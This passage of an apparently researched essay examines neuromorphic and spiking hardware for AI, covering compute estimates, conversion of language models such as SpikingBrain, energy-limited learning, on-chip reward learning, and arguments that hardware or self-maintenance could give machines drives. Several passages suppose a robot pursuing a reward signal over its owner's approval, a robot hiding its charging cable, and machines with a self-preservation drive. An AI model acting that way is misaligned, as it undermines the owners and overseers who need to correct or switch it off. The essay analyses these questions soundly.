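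Jacob Cannell, who has written about AI and brain-like hardware, thinks this approach underestimates the problem. He accepts the figure of 100 trillion synaptic events per second, but argues that a graphics card running a single brain-sized network can't reach its advertised speed. The brain's connections are so sparse that the card would spend its time waiting for data. If each operation needs about one byte from memory, the network needs 100 trillion bytes per second and a card delivers one trillion, so the network would need about 100 cards instead of one.

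Cannell doesn't think compression would solve this. A compact model has to use nearly all of its parameters for every answer, whereas a larger, sparser one can look up only the few it needs. In his view, the brain is like the larger model and uses more synapses to save energy and computation. So we can infer little about the size of an efficient circuit from the amount of information in a brain.

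The microcircuit results support him on the narrower point that a chip's peak speed is not the speed at which it can run a sparse spiking network. An RTX 4090 delivered about 3.5 billion synaptic events per second, roughly one for every 24,000 operations it is advertised to perform. At that rate, simulating a whole brain would take between 2,800 and 28,000 cards.

Byrnes replies that engineers can reorganise the computation to suit the chip instead of running a brain-like network, perhaps replacing a group of a hundred neurons with a few instructions. He also doubts that the brain's arrangement saves as much computation as Cannell believes. By his rough count, GPT-3 needed about a tenth as many operations to process a piece of text as the language areas of the cortex need for a thought. Cannell counted again and found them about equal, then added that the brain learns language from perhaps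 a hundredth of the data. If the brain needs all those synapses to learn efficiently, a compact AI might learn slowly even if it needs little computation to think.

They can't settle this without knowing the algorithm, and the answer matters less to the three views than to who could run such an AI. If it needed only one gaming PC, millions of people could run it; if it needed 100 graphics cards, a small company could. Another commenter, a computer engineer, assumed one byte per connection and estimated that it would need 960 data-centre processors costing perhaps $50 million, which he called easily affordable for AI companies. Batching would also ease Cannell's bottleneck, but not for copies of the AI that kept learning separately.

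## Whether spikes and energy limits change what a network learns

The networks compared so far had their connection strengths set before they were put on the chip. A chip might matter more while a network is still learning. If spikes or a tight energy budget led a network to acquire different knowledge or goals, AI built for neuromorphic hardware could differ from other AI trained on the same data.

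Engineers usually get a large spiking network by converting a conventional network that they have already trained or by training a spiking network directly. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods. A converted network has finished learning before it starts to spike, so spikes can influence learning only if engineers train with them.

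### Converting a trained network

A unit in a conventional network passes on a number, called its activation. Conversion replaces the number with spikes. Suppose the activation is 5 and the connection has weight w. The conventional network multiplies them and delivers 5w. The spiking network sends five spikes, each of which adds w to the receiving unit:

w + w + w + w + w = 5w

With w at 0.4, both networks deliver 2. The match is exact only if the receiving unit doesn't leak. If it kept 90 percent of its level at each step, like the unit in the earlier example, it would hold only about 1.64 after the fifth spike.

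Activations are rarely whole numbers, so converting them to spikes introduces rounding errors. With a weight of 0.4, an activation of 5.3 becomes five spikes and delivers 2 instead of 2.12. An engineer can shrink the error by letting each spike stand for 0.1, but the unit then has to send 53 spikes. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) identifies slowness as the main drawback of conversion, because the network needs many time steps to approximate the original activations accurately.

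Newer methods avoid the long wait by giving each time step a different value, as in binary notation. If the steps are worth 1, 2 and 4, a unit can send 5 by spiking in the first and third steps, which delivers w + 4w. In *A New Perspective on ANN-to-SNN Conversion*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the spikes directly from the bits in which a computer already stores the activation. With two time steps and three bits per step, their largest possible error is 1/128 of the firing threshold, compared with a quarter of the threshold for ordinary spike counting over two steps. Their method doesn't have to compute a membrane potential.

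A spike in such a scheme is a binary digit, and the network does the original network's arithmetic in a different notation. Conversion is therefore good evidence that spikes can represent what a conventional network has learned, but a converted network gives us no reason to expect a different kind of mind.

*LAS* (Chen, Song and Sun, 2025) reports lossless conversion for six language models and two that also handle images, where "lossless" means that test scores didn't fall. The method includes a special neuron for outliers, the few activations that are far larger than the rest. The converted version of the largest model, OPT-66B, did 2 percent better than the original on one language test. The change in score means that some answers changed, so the two versions don't always behave identically.

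### Training with a stand-in for the missing derivative

Training a spiking network directly is harder because of the threshold. Suppose a unit's level reaches 0.9, the threshold is 1, and the network would have given the right answer if the unit had fired. Backpropagation calculates how the output would change if a weight increased slightly. With a slightly larger weight, the level might reach 0.91, but the unit still wouldn't fire and the output would be the same, so the derivative is zero and the weight never changes. At the threshold, the output jumps, so no ordinary derivative exists there.

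Engineers get around this with a surrogate gradient. The unit still fires or stays silent when the network runs forwards, but the training program substitutes a smoother function when it works backwards. The program then treats a level of 0.91 as slightly better than 0.9 and keeps raising the weight until the unit fires. Cramer and colleagues used this kind of method with BrainScaleS-2.

Surrogate gradients let a network learn while it is spiking, so it could in principle learn solutions that depend on spike timing. But the method is computationally demanding, because the program has to work backwards through every time step as well as every layer. Gu and colleagues call conversion the dominant approach, both because of this demand and because a surrogate gradient is only an approximation.

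Zhou and colleagues use a compromise that other groups have also adopted. During training, each unit outputs a whole number, such as 3, in a single step. When the network is in use, the unit sends three separate spikes instead. As a surrogate, the training program treats the rounding step as a straight line with a slope of 1 inside the permitted range and 0 outside it. Training this way is much faster on a graphics processor, but the network learns from coarse whole numbers, so spike timing plays no part in the learning.

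In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add spikes to already trained LLaMA and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters, rather than training a spiking network. They compare the results mainly with ordinary methods for storing numbers in four bits, which is the right comparison because their method changes the models mostly by rounding.

### SpikingBrain

The best-known large spiking language models come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Pan, Feng and colleagues introduced the first two in *SpikingBrain* (September 2025). Both started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters.

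The team first changed how the model handles long texts. A standard transformer uses attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones. In the smaller SpikingBrain model, half the layers attend to only the last 4,000 or so tokens, while the other half compress everything earlier into a memory of fixed size. To make the larger model, which has 76 billion parameters, the team copied parts of the original into 16 "experts" and added a router that picks one of them for each token, plus a shared expert that is always active.

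Next, the team trained the altered models on roughly 150 billion more tokens, about 2 percent of what training from scratch typically takes, and then on examples of dialogue and reasoning. They used hundreds of graphics processors made by MetaX, another Chinese company.

Spikes were the last addition. The program sets a threshold from the average size of the activations in a layer, divides each activation by it, and rounds the result to a spike count. If the threshold is 0.3, for example, an activation of 1.5 becomes five spikes, and the program multiplies the result by 0.3 again at the end. The units have no leak. Adding spikes to the smaller model took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor. About 69 percent of its time slots then contained no spike. (Zhou and colleagues object that a threshold calculated from the whole input doesn't fit hardware in which each unit responds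 only to the spikes it receives.)

*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) followed in April with a 5-billion-parameter model made from Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The team replaced the attention mechanism in 35 of its 36 layers, which initially raised its prediction error nearly to the level of guessing. They then trained the altered model to imitate the original, and after three billion tokens it had recovered about 96 percent of the original's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Next they trained it on long documents, instructions and worked reasoning, all on Nvidia A100 graphics processors. About 64 percent of the finished model's time slots contained no spike.

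The scores make it possible to separate the effect of the new architecture from the effect of the spikes:

| | SpikingBrain 1.0, 7B | SpikingBrain 1.0, 76B | SpikingBrain 2.0, 5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| MMLU, source model | 74.2 | 75.3 | 72.5 |
| MMLU, altered model without spikes | 65.8 | 73.6 | 69.1 |
| Average over several tests, without spikes | 70.0 | 73.0 | 63.9 |
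| Same average, with spikes | 68.8 | 71.3 | 63.5 |

The last two rows use different tests for the two generations, so scores in those rows can be compared only within a column. In the 7B model, the new architecture and retraining lowered the MMLU score by more than 8 points, while spikes and 8-bit weights together lowered scores by about 1 point on average. In the 76B model, the two drops were about equal. In SpikingBrain 2.0, spikes lowered scores by less than half a point.

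The new attention mechanisms aren't specific to neuromorphic chips. They also reduce the computing needed to process long texts on graphics processors. At 4 million tokens, SpikingBrain 2.0 starts its answer in about a tenth of the time the original takes. The team also made a version of the model that uses ordinary 8-bit numbers on graphics processors, and its average score was within 0.3 points of the spiking version's.

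Neither generation has run at full size on a neuromorphic chip. For the first, the team estimated that the arithmetic would use almost 98 percent less energy than ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, but acknowledged that this assumes ideal hardware. For the second, they designed a circuit that, in simulation, used 46.5 percent less power than a conventional 8-bit circuit at the same clock speed.

Both papers compare the models' design with the brain, likening the fixed-size memory to human memory and the experts to specialised brain areas. These are loose analogies. The models got nearly all their knowledge from a conventional transformer, and they learned it by predicting text.

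### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu and colleagues put part of their language model on Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip. They first had to rewrite the model in the whole-number arithmetic that the chip supports. When they tested the rewritten model on a graphics processor, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, it averaged 39.6 percent on six language tests, the same as the original.

Abreu and colleagues then built one of the model's 24 blocks on a single Loihi 2 chip and report that its output closely matched the simulation. The units send messages that carry a number, which Loihi 2 allows, instead of all-or-nothing spikes. So the clearest example of a language model on neuromorphic hardware uses the chip's sparse communication and local memory, but not spikes, the feature that makes the hardware seem most like a brain.

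Before rounding anything, the researchers replaced the model's specialised graphics-processor code with simpler code that did the same calculations on the same type of chip. Tiny numerical differences lowered the average score from 39.6 to 39.4. Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed the score by about the same amount.

Rounding isn't always so harmless. With 8-bit activations and an increase in a small constant that keeps one of the calculations stable, the average fell to 35.4, and the score on one set of easy science questions dropped from about 42 to 27. Engineers who move a model to a new chip therefore have to check whether its behavior has changed, even if they didn't intend to change it.

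### Would a refusal survive?

Almost all the checks so far have measured ability. The SpikingBrain papers, LAS and the work by Xu and colleagues all concentrate on areas such as knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. For safety, we would also want to know whether a converted model still refuses dangerous requests and whether it has become more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). No published test seems to have measured either before and after conversion.

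We couldn't have learned much from the first SpikingBrain models anyway, because they were built from a base model. That model had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, so it had few such dispositions to lose.

SpikingBrain 2.0 provides the closest available evidence, because it was converted from a model that was already an assistant. Pan and colleagues report that its trained ability to follow instructions degraded substantially during conversion unless they trained it on instructions again. Even with that retraining, it scored 68.8 on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit, while the original model scored 81.0. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell much less, from 72.5 to 69.1.

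The spikes didn't cause this drop, because the team measured it in a version without them. The likely causes are the new attention mechanism and the retraining. The team believes the remaining gap comes mainly from having too little instruction data, of lower quality than other developers have. Their training data for reasoning also included some safety examples, so the model may have partly relearned to refuse instead of retaining that behavior.

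Adding spikes to a finished model is a much smaller change and seems unlikely to remove a firm refusal. But the rounding involved can change a close decision, and an average over multiple-choice questions could hide a change in rare, dangerous cases. The SpikingBrain teams measured the effect of spikes on models that hadn't yet had instruction training, so they haven't shown how spikes affect the way an assistant behaves.

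A laboratory could test this with little effort by putting the same few hundred harmful requests to the original model, the retrained model and the spiking model, and counting the answers that changed at each stage. It wouldn't need a neuromorphic chip, since a graphics processor can do the same rounding. Until somebody runs this test, developers should treat a converted model as a new model and repeat its safety tests. The first SpikingBrain paper advises users to add their own guardrails and moderation filters, which is sensible while the effects of conversion are untested.

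### Networks that learn to save energy

Conversion aims to preserve what a network has learned. Some neuroscientists have instead trained networks under physical limits to see whether those limits explain features of the brain.

One such feature is predictive coding, the theory that the brain suppresses sensory input it can predict, prioritising surprises. Many versions of the theory assume a hierarchy in which higher areas send predictions down and lower areas send errors up. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues tested whether this wiring has to be built in (*Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, 2022). They trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, to use as little energy as possible in predictable surroundings. The networks developed some units that made predictions and others that signalled errors, with suitable excitatory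 and inhibitory connections between them.

A small calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a unit receives an input of 3 whenever a certain image appears, and its energy use equals the size of its total input. A second unit can predict the image and send −3, which cancels the input, but sending the prediction costs 1. If the image appears with probability p, the average costs are:

without prediction: 3p

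with prediction: 3(1 − p) + 1

Prediction uses less energy when p is above two-thirds. If the image is less likely than that, the second unit wastes energy cancelling inputs that never arrive. The energy limit therefore leads to prediction only when the surroundings are predictable enough.

Two groups have since extended the result. In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) trained a recurrent network on a series of patches from an image, as if an eye were jumping around it, along with a copy of each eye-movement command. The training objective was to minimise the units' preactivation, the total input a unit receives before it applies its activation function. The network learned to predict what the eye would see next and to inhibit that input. To do so, it also learned to convert positions relative to the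 eye into positions in the image, although the objective did not include positions.

Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) tried the idea with more realistic spiking neurons with several compartments, in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*. As their title indicates, optimising energy produced properties of predictive coding there too. Ali and colleagues had already got predictive coding from units that don't spike, so the cause is the pressure to save energy, not the spikes.

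### Networks that pay for their wiring

Long connections are expensive for a brain because they take up space and need energy to grow and maintain. Achterberg and colleagues (2023) made artificial networks pay a wiring cost during training, and the networks developed brain-like structure. A simple training objective of this kind would be

task error + γ × the sum of (connection strength × distance)

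where γ sets how much wiring matters. With γ at 1, a connection of strength 0.5 costs 2 if the units are 4 apart but only 0.5 if they are 1 apart. A long connection therefore survives only if it helps a lot with the task.

*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, from 2026, extends this by using the real positions of brain regions. Only the networks with a spatial layout could predict activity in human brain scans that had not been used for training, and only when the layout matched the true arrangement of regions. The networks first developed a structure that reflected the geometry, then lost some of it as they learned the task. So the physical limit shaped the networks most where it didn't interfere with the task.

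### The limits were lines of code

These experiments are good evidence that physical limits can shape what a network learns, but much weaker evidence that hardware does, because the limits were part of the training objective. A programmer could remove the energy or wiring term without changing the computer. Running the same program on a more efficient chip wouldn't have made the networks any better at prediction, since the electricity the machine used played no part in their training.

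Natural selection acted on the energy that brains actually used. A neuromorphic chip uses little power, but that doesn't push a network's weights toward saving energy unless someone measures the power use and makes it part of the training.

A chip can also impose a limit without any extra term. A network that learns on BrainScaleS-2 has to work with the chip's small number of synapses. But a programmer could set the same limit for a network on a graphics processor, and would presumably get much the same result.

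What the hardware does change is which limits are worth imposing. When Richter and colleagues trained their language model to produce zeros for Loihi 2 to skip, their training objective was

prediction error + λ × (1 − estimated share of zeros)

With λ at 1, the 370-million-parameter model could skip about 64 percent of its multiplications and additions, and its average test score fell from 41.9 to 41.2. With λ at 2, it could skip 76 percent, and the score fell to 39.7. Richter and colleagues introduced the penalty gradually to avoid silencing units before the model had learned important features of the data.

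The model cut activity more in some layers than in others. At the stronger setting, it silenced about 93 percent of the inputs to one large layer that tolerates zeros well, but only about 62 percent of the inputs to one of the layers that update its running memory. This is a small example of the steering view, since the chip gave the engineers a reason to add the penalty, and the penalty changed how the model stored and processed information.

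### Representations or goals

All these effects concern how a network encodes information or how its connections are structured. Such limits may also make individual neurons easier to read. None of the experiments shows a change in goals, and they weren't designed to detect one. Nortmann and colleagues' network had no task except saving energy. In the 2026 wiring experiment, the researchers chose the task that the networks learned. Richter and colleagues checked whether their model still answered questions correctly, not whether it had become more or less honest.

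An energy limit could still affect goals, and the simplest way is through the reward. Suppose the household robot that learns from its owner's thanks can clear the table carefully or quickly. If it's careful, it checks whether each guest has finished. This uses 0.6 units of energy and always earns thanks, worth 1. If it's quick, it uses 0.1 units and earns thanks eight times in ten, for an average of 0.8. A programmer now subtracts λ times the energy from the reward:

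careful: 1 − 0.6λ

quick: 0.8 − 0.1λ

The two are equal when λ is 0.4. The robot learns to be careful when λ is lower, and to take plates from people who are still eating when it is higher. The energy cost changes what the robot pursues only because it is now part of the reward function, as Byrnes would expect.

An energy limit might also change a robot's goal by changing what its network represents. During training, the owner's approval and presses of the "thank you" button nearly always go together. A network without an energy limit might represent both. Penalizing every active unit favors representing only one, and button presses are probably easier to detect than approval. Robots with these two networks would behave alike until button presses stopped matching approval, for instance because a child started playing with the button.

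This is speculation, and the effect could go the other way if approval were the more compact explanation of what the robot had seen. Researchers could test it on graphics processors by training two sets of agents on the same reward, one with an energy penalty and one without, and then separating the reward signal from what it was supposed to represent. If the penalised agents followed the signal more often than the others, energy limits would matter for alignment as well as efficiency.

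## Whether the hardware itself could give a system drives

The household robot's motives always came from code that somebody wrote, but the hardware itself could seem to supply a drive in two ways. Some neuromorphic chips adjust their own connections in response to reward, much as brains do, and living tissue has needs that nobody programmed.

### How a chip learns from reward

In on-chip learning, the chip changes its own connection strengths, often while it is in use. Learning from reward is difficult because the reward usually comes late. For example, a robot clears a table, and its owner presses a "thank you" button several seconds later, when different neurons are firing. The chip therefore needs some record of which connections were involved in clearing the table.

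That record is the eligibility trace, a number at each connection that rises with joint activity and then fades. When a reward signal arrives, the chip calculates

weight change = learning rate × reward signal × eligibility trace

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the trace has faded to 0.5. A reward of +1 strengthens the connection by 0.05, and a reward of −1 weakens it by 0.05. If the trace had faded to 0.1, the change would be 0.01 either way, and if it had faded to zero, the connection wouldn't change.

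This is the three-factor rule mentioned earlier, with reward as the third factor. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (2018) traces the idea to the 1960s or earlier. In the brain, the third factor could be a chemical such as dopamine, which reaches many connections at once and affects the speed and direction of learning.

BrainScaleS-2, the analogue chip from Heidelberg, uses a variant that subtracts the recent average reward from the latest one, according to *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019). The chip therefore learns from results that are better or worse than usual. With the same learning rate, a trace of 0.5 and an average reward of 0.8, a reward of 1 strengthens the connection by 0.01 and a reward of 0.6 weakens it by 0.01. The reward of 0.6 would have strengthened the connection if the average had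 been below 0.6.

*Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) describes an early test in which a prototype of this chip learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. Analogue circuits ran the neurons, while a small digital processor on the same chip simulated the game and calculated the weight changes. The chip was at least ten times faster than an equivalent software simulation and used about a thousandth of the energy.

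The chip's physics did affect the learning, because electrical noise made the network's behaviour vary from one attempt to the next. This variation let the agent try different moves without a separate source of randomness. The reward, not the noise, determined which moves it kept.

The designer still decides what triggers the reward signal. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) describes the learning rules on Intel's Loihi chips as fully programmable, so the designer chooses those too.

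An engineer could wire a chip's reward signal to the battery gauge, which would give the chip a built-in drive something like hunger. This would be the same reward function as the charging robot's, implemented in wiring instead of code. It would matter for safety mainly because nobody could change it with a software update, and a manufacturer could create the same problem on an ordinary processor by storing the reward code in permanent memory.

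### Balancing a pole and hitting a puck

Nesbit, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *All On-Board*, put a complete learning agent on a Loihi 2 chip, along with a simulation of its environment. The task, called CartPole, is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The agent sorts the pole's angle into six ranges and its speed of rotation into twelve. That gives 72 possible situations, and the agent stores a value for pushing left and a value for pushing right in each one. The researchers set the reward at +1 for every step on which the pole stayed up and the cart stayed within bounds, and at −1 otherwise.

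The agents used Q-learning, a method from 1989 that resembles the household robot's rule but also takes account of rewards the agent expects later. The team trained 1,000 agents on the chip and 1,000 on a laptop's processor, in batches of 100 that trained for different lengths of time. In the best batch on the chip, 36 agents learned to balance the pole, compared with 62 in the best batch on the laptop. The team thinks the chip's less precise arithmetic and cruder random numbers explain most of the gap. Although the agents on the chip did worse, there is no sign that they were pursuing anything other than the task.

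The chip's board used about 67 times less energy per action than the laptop's processor. The paper's headline figure of more than 1,000 times excludes the power that both machines draw when idle.

One detail of this experiment shows how hardware could affect what an agent values. The chip counts each successful step as 8 points, and each step further into the future counts for 1 percent less. Keeping the pole up forever would therefore be worth 8 ÷ 0.01 = 800 points. But the chip stores each value in eight bits, and the team capped the values at 126. An agent with this cap can't distinguish a prospect worth 300 points from one worth 700, because it stores both as 126. A more capable agent with such a limit might neglect large long-term benefits. The limit isn't specific to neuromorphic hardware, though, and the researchers gave the agents on the laptop the same one.

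In *Training slow silicon neurons to control extremely fast robots*, Ambrosini, Blakowski and colleagues (2026) used a chip closer to biology, with 1,020 analogue neurons, to play air hockey with a simulated robot arm. The connections into the analogue neurons were random and never changed. An ordinary computer read the neurons' spikes and used a three-factor rule to learn which of two arm movements to make. After up to 2,000 attempts, the system hit the puck successfully 96 to 98 percent of the time in the harder versions of the task.

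The team's reward formula gave 20 points for sending the puck far enough forward and a small bonus for contact that moved it in the right direction. It subtracted 0.1 points for each step that earned neither. At 50 steps per second, the arm lost 5 points for each second of delay, so a hit after one second earned a total of about 15 points and a hit after two seconds about 10. The trained arm might look impatient because of this penalty, which the team could remove without changing the chip.

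Spiking itself doesn't seem to change what an agent learns to pursue either. In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control*, Hunter, Shuvo and Roy (2026) trained simulated two-legged walkers on ordinary computers. Half chose their actions with a spiking network and half with a conventional one. The scores didn't differ significantly at any of the four network sizes tested. However, there were only ten runs of each kind, and scores varied so much between runs that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

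In that experiment, the networks that learned to predict reward were conventional in both kinds of agent. Engineers can discard them after training and put only the spiking part on a neuromorphic chip. Arfa, Vogginger and Mayr (2025), in *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform*, similarly trained spiking agents in ordinary software, then rounded the weights to eight bits, adjusted the firing thresholds and moved the agents to SpiNNaker2. In one reported comparison with a graphics card, the chip got the same perfect score on CartPole and did slightly better on a second task, while using 24 to 32 times less energy. A chip used in this way receives no reward, so the agent learned to pursue whatever it pursues before it was moved there.

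### Set points and goals

Some people look for drives at a lower level, in the way neurons regulate themselves. Many neurons in the brain adjust their sensitivity so that they fire neither too much nor too little. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, treat the firing rate of a spiking unit on a neuromorphic chip as something the system has to keep steady, as a body keeps its temperature steady. Biologists call this regulation homeostasis, and the value the system returns to is its set point.

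A neuron can do this by changing its threshold. Suppose the threshold of the leaky unit from the earlier example rises by 0.09 whenever the unit fires and falls by 0.01 on every silent step. If the unit fires on every tenth step, the changes cancel, because one rise of 0.09 balances nine falls of 0.01. With an input of 0.3 and a threshold of 1, the unit fires on every fourth step, so the threshold rises by a net 0.06 each cycle. It keeps rising until it reaches about 1.9, where the unit fires on every tenth step.

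This unit has a set point, but that doesn't give the whole system a drive. The unit can't predict what will happen, and it can make only one kind of correction. An experimenter can tell a set point from a goal by blocking the usual way of reaching it. If the threshold can't move, the unit keeps firing too often. A thermostat likewise keeps the heating on when a window is open, and never closes the window. But if someone blocks the charging robot's dock, the robot looks for another socket, because it has a model of the house and can compare ways of getting charged.

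A set point can become the basis of a drive if its error reaches a system that learns and plans. In Byrnes's two-part account of the brain, hunger works roughly like this. Programmers can do the same by rewarding a robot for getting closer to a set point:

reward = old distance from the set point − new distance

If the set point is a battery charge of 80 percent, the robot earns 20 points for going from 30 to 50 percent, because its distance from the set point falls from 50 to 30. It loses 20 points for going from 80 to 100 percent. This robot therefore has a reason to stop charging at 80 percent, unlike the earlier one, which earned a reward for any increase.

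Ororbia and Friston add an intermediate case, called allostasis, in which a system acts before anything has gone wrong. For example, a robot might charge itself in the afternoon because guests are coming in the evening. The robot has to predict its future state to do this, which brings it closer to having a goal. But a simple timer could also make it charge every afternoon, so acting early doesn't by itself prove that a system is planning.

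### The case for drives from self-maintenance

The best argument that hardware could supply drives starts from the fact that living things have to keep themselves intact. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) observes that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. An animal's goals are its own in a way that a chess program's aren't, because the animal will die if it doesn't regulate its body. The paper proposes robots with an overall goal of self-preservation. Drawing on work with soft materials, it suggests that such machines could have something equivalent to feelings, which would help them evaluate their own behaviour and care about what they do.

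Ororbia and Friston connect this idea more closely to hardware through "mortal computation", Geoffrey Hinton's term for computation that can't be separated from the machine that performs it. Conventional software doesn't depend on any one computer surviving, whereas a mortal computer loses what it has learned when its hardware fails. In Ororbia and Friston's view, a mortal computer's behaviour comes from a "primal impetus" to keep itself going in a changing environment, and most of what it does serves its basic needs.

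Their definition has five conditions. Roughly, a mortal computer has a physical boundary and an internal model of its surroundings. To survive, it must maintain certain states, such as a safe temperature, and it has mechanisms for doing so. It adapts its inferences, learning and structure according to a single principle. Its designers develop the hardware and software together. The most advanced kind would also repair and reproduce itself.

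Living tissue makes the idea more plausible. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, points out that even a single neuron constantly rebuilds the conditions for its own survival. He cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear metabolic waste. If so, some of the brain's signals partly serve to maintain the neurons that send them. A silicon neuron has no such waste to clear, so it would not need those spikes for its own upkeep.

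The argument also reflects a real difference between needs and reward functions. A programmer can delete the charging robot's reward for charging, and the robot will then let its battery run flat, but nobody can delete a cell's need for energy. If drives grew directly out of such needs, they would be much harder to remove than a line of code.

A need doesn't produce a drive by itself. A car needs fuel but does nothing to get it. People need oxygen constantly, but their urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood. Someone who breathes pure nitrogen still gets rid of carbon dioxide, so they may feel little discomfort and pass out without warning. The urge depends mainly on a carbon dioxide detector, which had to evolve along with its connection to behaviour. Engineers would have to build something equivalent into a machine, even one made of living cells.

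Ororbia and Friston also rely on the free energy principle, Friston's theory that things which persist can be described as if they were gathering evidence for their own existence. They acknowledge in a footnote that the theory strictly runs in the opposite direction from their account of motivation. It starts with a system that persists and then describes that system as having a purpose. That description may be useful, but it doesn't show that the system plans to survive. One of their five examples of existing mortal computers is the homeostat, a machine built by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. It tried random switch settings until its readings returned to an acceptable range, and it could recover even after someone cut a wire. The homeostat did not understand what it was doing, and it posed no danger to anyone who wanted to switch it off.

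### Wanting and feeling

People often combine the argument about self-maintenance with an argument about consciousness. Seth's main claim in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) is that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that computation may not be enough to produce it. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which he describes as mainly a matter of doing things, and accepts that AI systems may already be intelligent in some ways.

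Even if Seth is right, a machine could have goals without having feelings. A robot that hides its charging cable from its owner causes the same trouble whether or not it feels anxious about losing power. A culture of living neurons might also feel something without being able to plan or pursue goals. Whether a system can suffer matters a great deal for how people should treat it, but it isn't evidence about what the system will try to do.

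*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that Seth is open to consciousness in AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If Kleiner is right, it may be possible to build some of them into machines.

Man and Damasio connect wanting and feeling more closely, since they see feelings as a source of motivation. This seems reasonable for animals, since the unpleasantness of hunger is part of what makes us look for food. But the set-point formula gives a robot a reason to charge itself without assuming that it feels anything. Ororbia and Friston go further and suggest that a mortal computer might be sentient, have moral status and even care about others. These are separate claims, and showing that a machine maintains itself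 wouldn't establish any of them.

### A body made of software

Ordinary neuromorphic chips don't maintain themselves. A Loihi 2 chip can't replace a broken transistor or find its own electricity, and its power supply doesn't depend on whether its network succeeds at a task such as balancing a pole. It may have circuits that protect it from overheating, but so do graphics cards, and people don't generally think a graphics card has a drive to stay cool.

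Ororbia and Friston see neuromorphic chips as a promising route to mortal computing, because the chips keep memory beside computation and lead engineers to design hardware and software together. They also point out that a rarely useful connection can weaken until it effectively disappears, which they regard as a simple way for a chip to change its own structure. But none of their five existing examples is a neuromorphic chip. The examples are the homeostat, iron threads that grow in an acidic solution, small machines made of frog cells, cultured brain tissue, and computing systems based on fungi and moulds.

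On this argument, the rack of living neurons in Singapore is a better candidate for having drives than any silicon chip, because its cells maintain themselves. But a cell that keeps itself alive doesn't give the whole culture a goal. The culture would also need to sense its own condition, learn what affects it and act on what it learned.

A machine can also have a vulnerable "body" that exists only in software. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits that could help or harm them. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise a network's learning rate, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, the network identified a digit and decided whether to accept its effect. To decide, it simulated two versions of itself, one with the changed learning rate and one without, and compared how well they classified recent images. If it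 misread the digit, it could damage its own ability to learn.

The researchers then swapped the labels of two digits during training, so that, for example, every picture of a nine now counted as a zero. When they did this rarely or not at all, a network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the vulnerable one. When they did it 500 times during each pass through the data, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the vulnerable network kept improving. They got similar results with pictures of clothing.

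Man and colleagues criticise earlier work in which programmers had a system keep an arbitrary number within a range. In their own network, the regulated quantity affects how well the network can go on regulating itself. That is a real difference, but programmers still chose which digits were harmful and programmed the network to favour the more accurate version of itself. The researchers also didn't compare it with standard methods for adjusting learning rates automatically, so the benefit may have come from the adjustable rate rather than from vulnerability. The experiment also gave the network no opportunity to protect itself from being switched off.

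The whole experiment ran in MATLAB, a program for ordinary computers, and the network's "need" was a variable. So whatever advantage the need provided didn't require a neuromorphic chip or a physical body.

Ororbia and Friston say their definition doesn't require a particular material. They leave open whether a simulated environment would be enough and how accurately a simulation would have to reproduce a body. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the software of a mortal computer has no meaning apart from its hardware. Minai (2025) is more explicit in *Bounded Alignment*, where he says that any generally intelligent agent, physical or virtual, needs built-in drives, starting with self-preservation. Byrnes would dispute how many of those drives are necessary, but neither he nor Minai makes the drives depend on the chip.

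An agent can't learn from its own destruction, so it has to learn from earlier warnings, such as pain, hunger or a falling battery gauge. A network learns the same thing from a reading of 20 percent whether the battery is real or simulated. This weakens one possible defense of the material view, which is that a simulated body has nothing at stake because the programmer can restart it if its battery runs out.

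Real destruction could still affect which machines people build. If robots that avoided damage lasted longer, and manufacturers kept copying the longest-lasting designs, self-protective robots would become more common even if nobody intended it. Evolution gave animals their drives in the same way. This selection would take many generations of machines, however, and could favour self-protective software on any kind of chip.

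In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, the biologist Michael Levin makes the more unusual suggestion that even simple systems can have motivations that come from neither their algorithm nor their engineering. If he is right, inspecting a system's reward function won't reveal all its motivations, and Byrnes's account is incomplete. But Levin acknowledges that the source he proposes for these motivations is highly controversial. One of his main examples is a study of sorting algorithms, which run on any computer, so his view gives no particular reason to expect more drives from neuromorphic hardware than from other hardware.

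### Self-preservation without a survival drive

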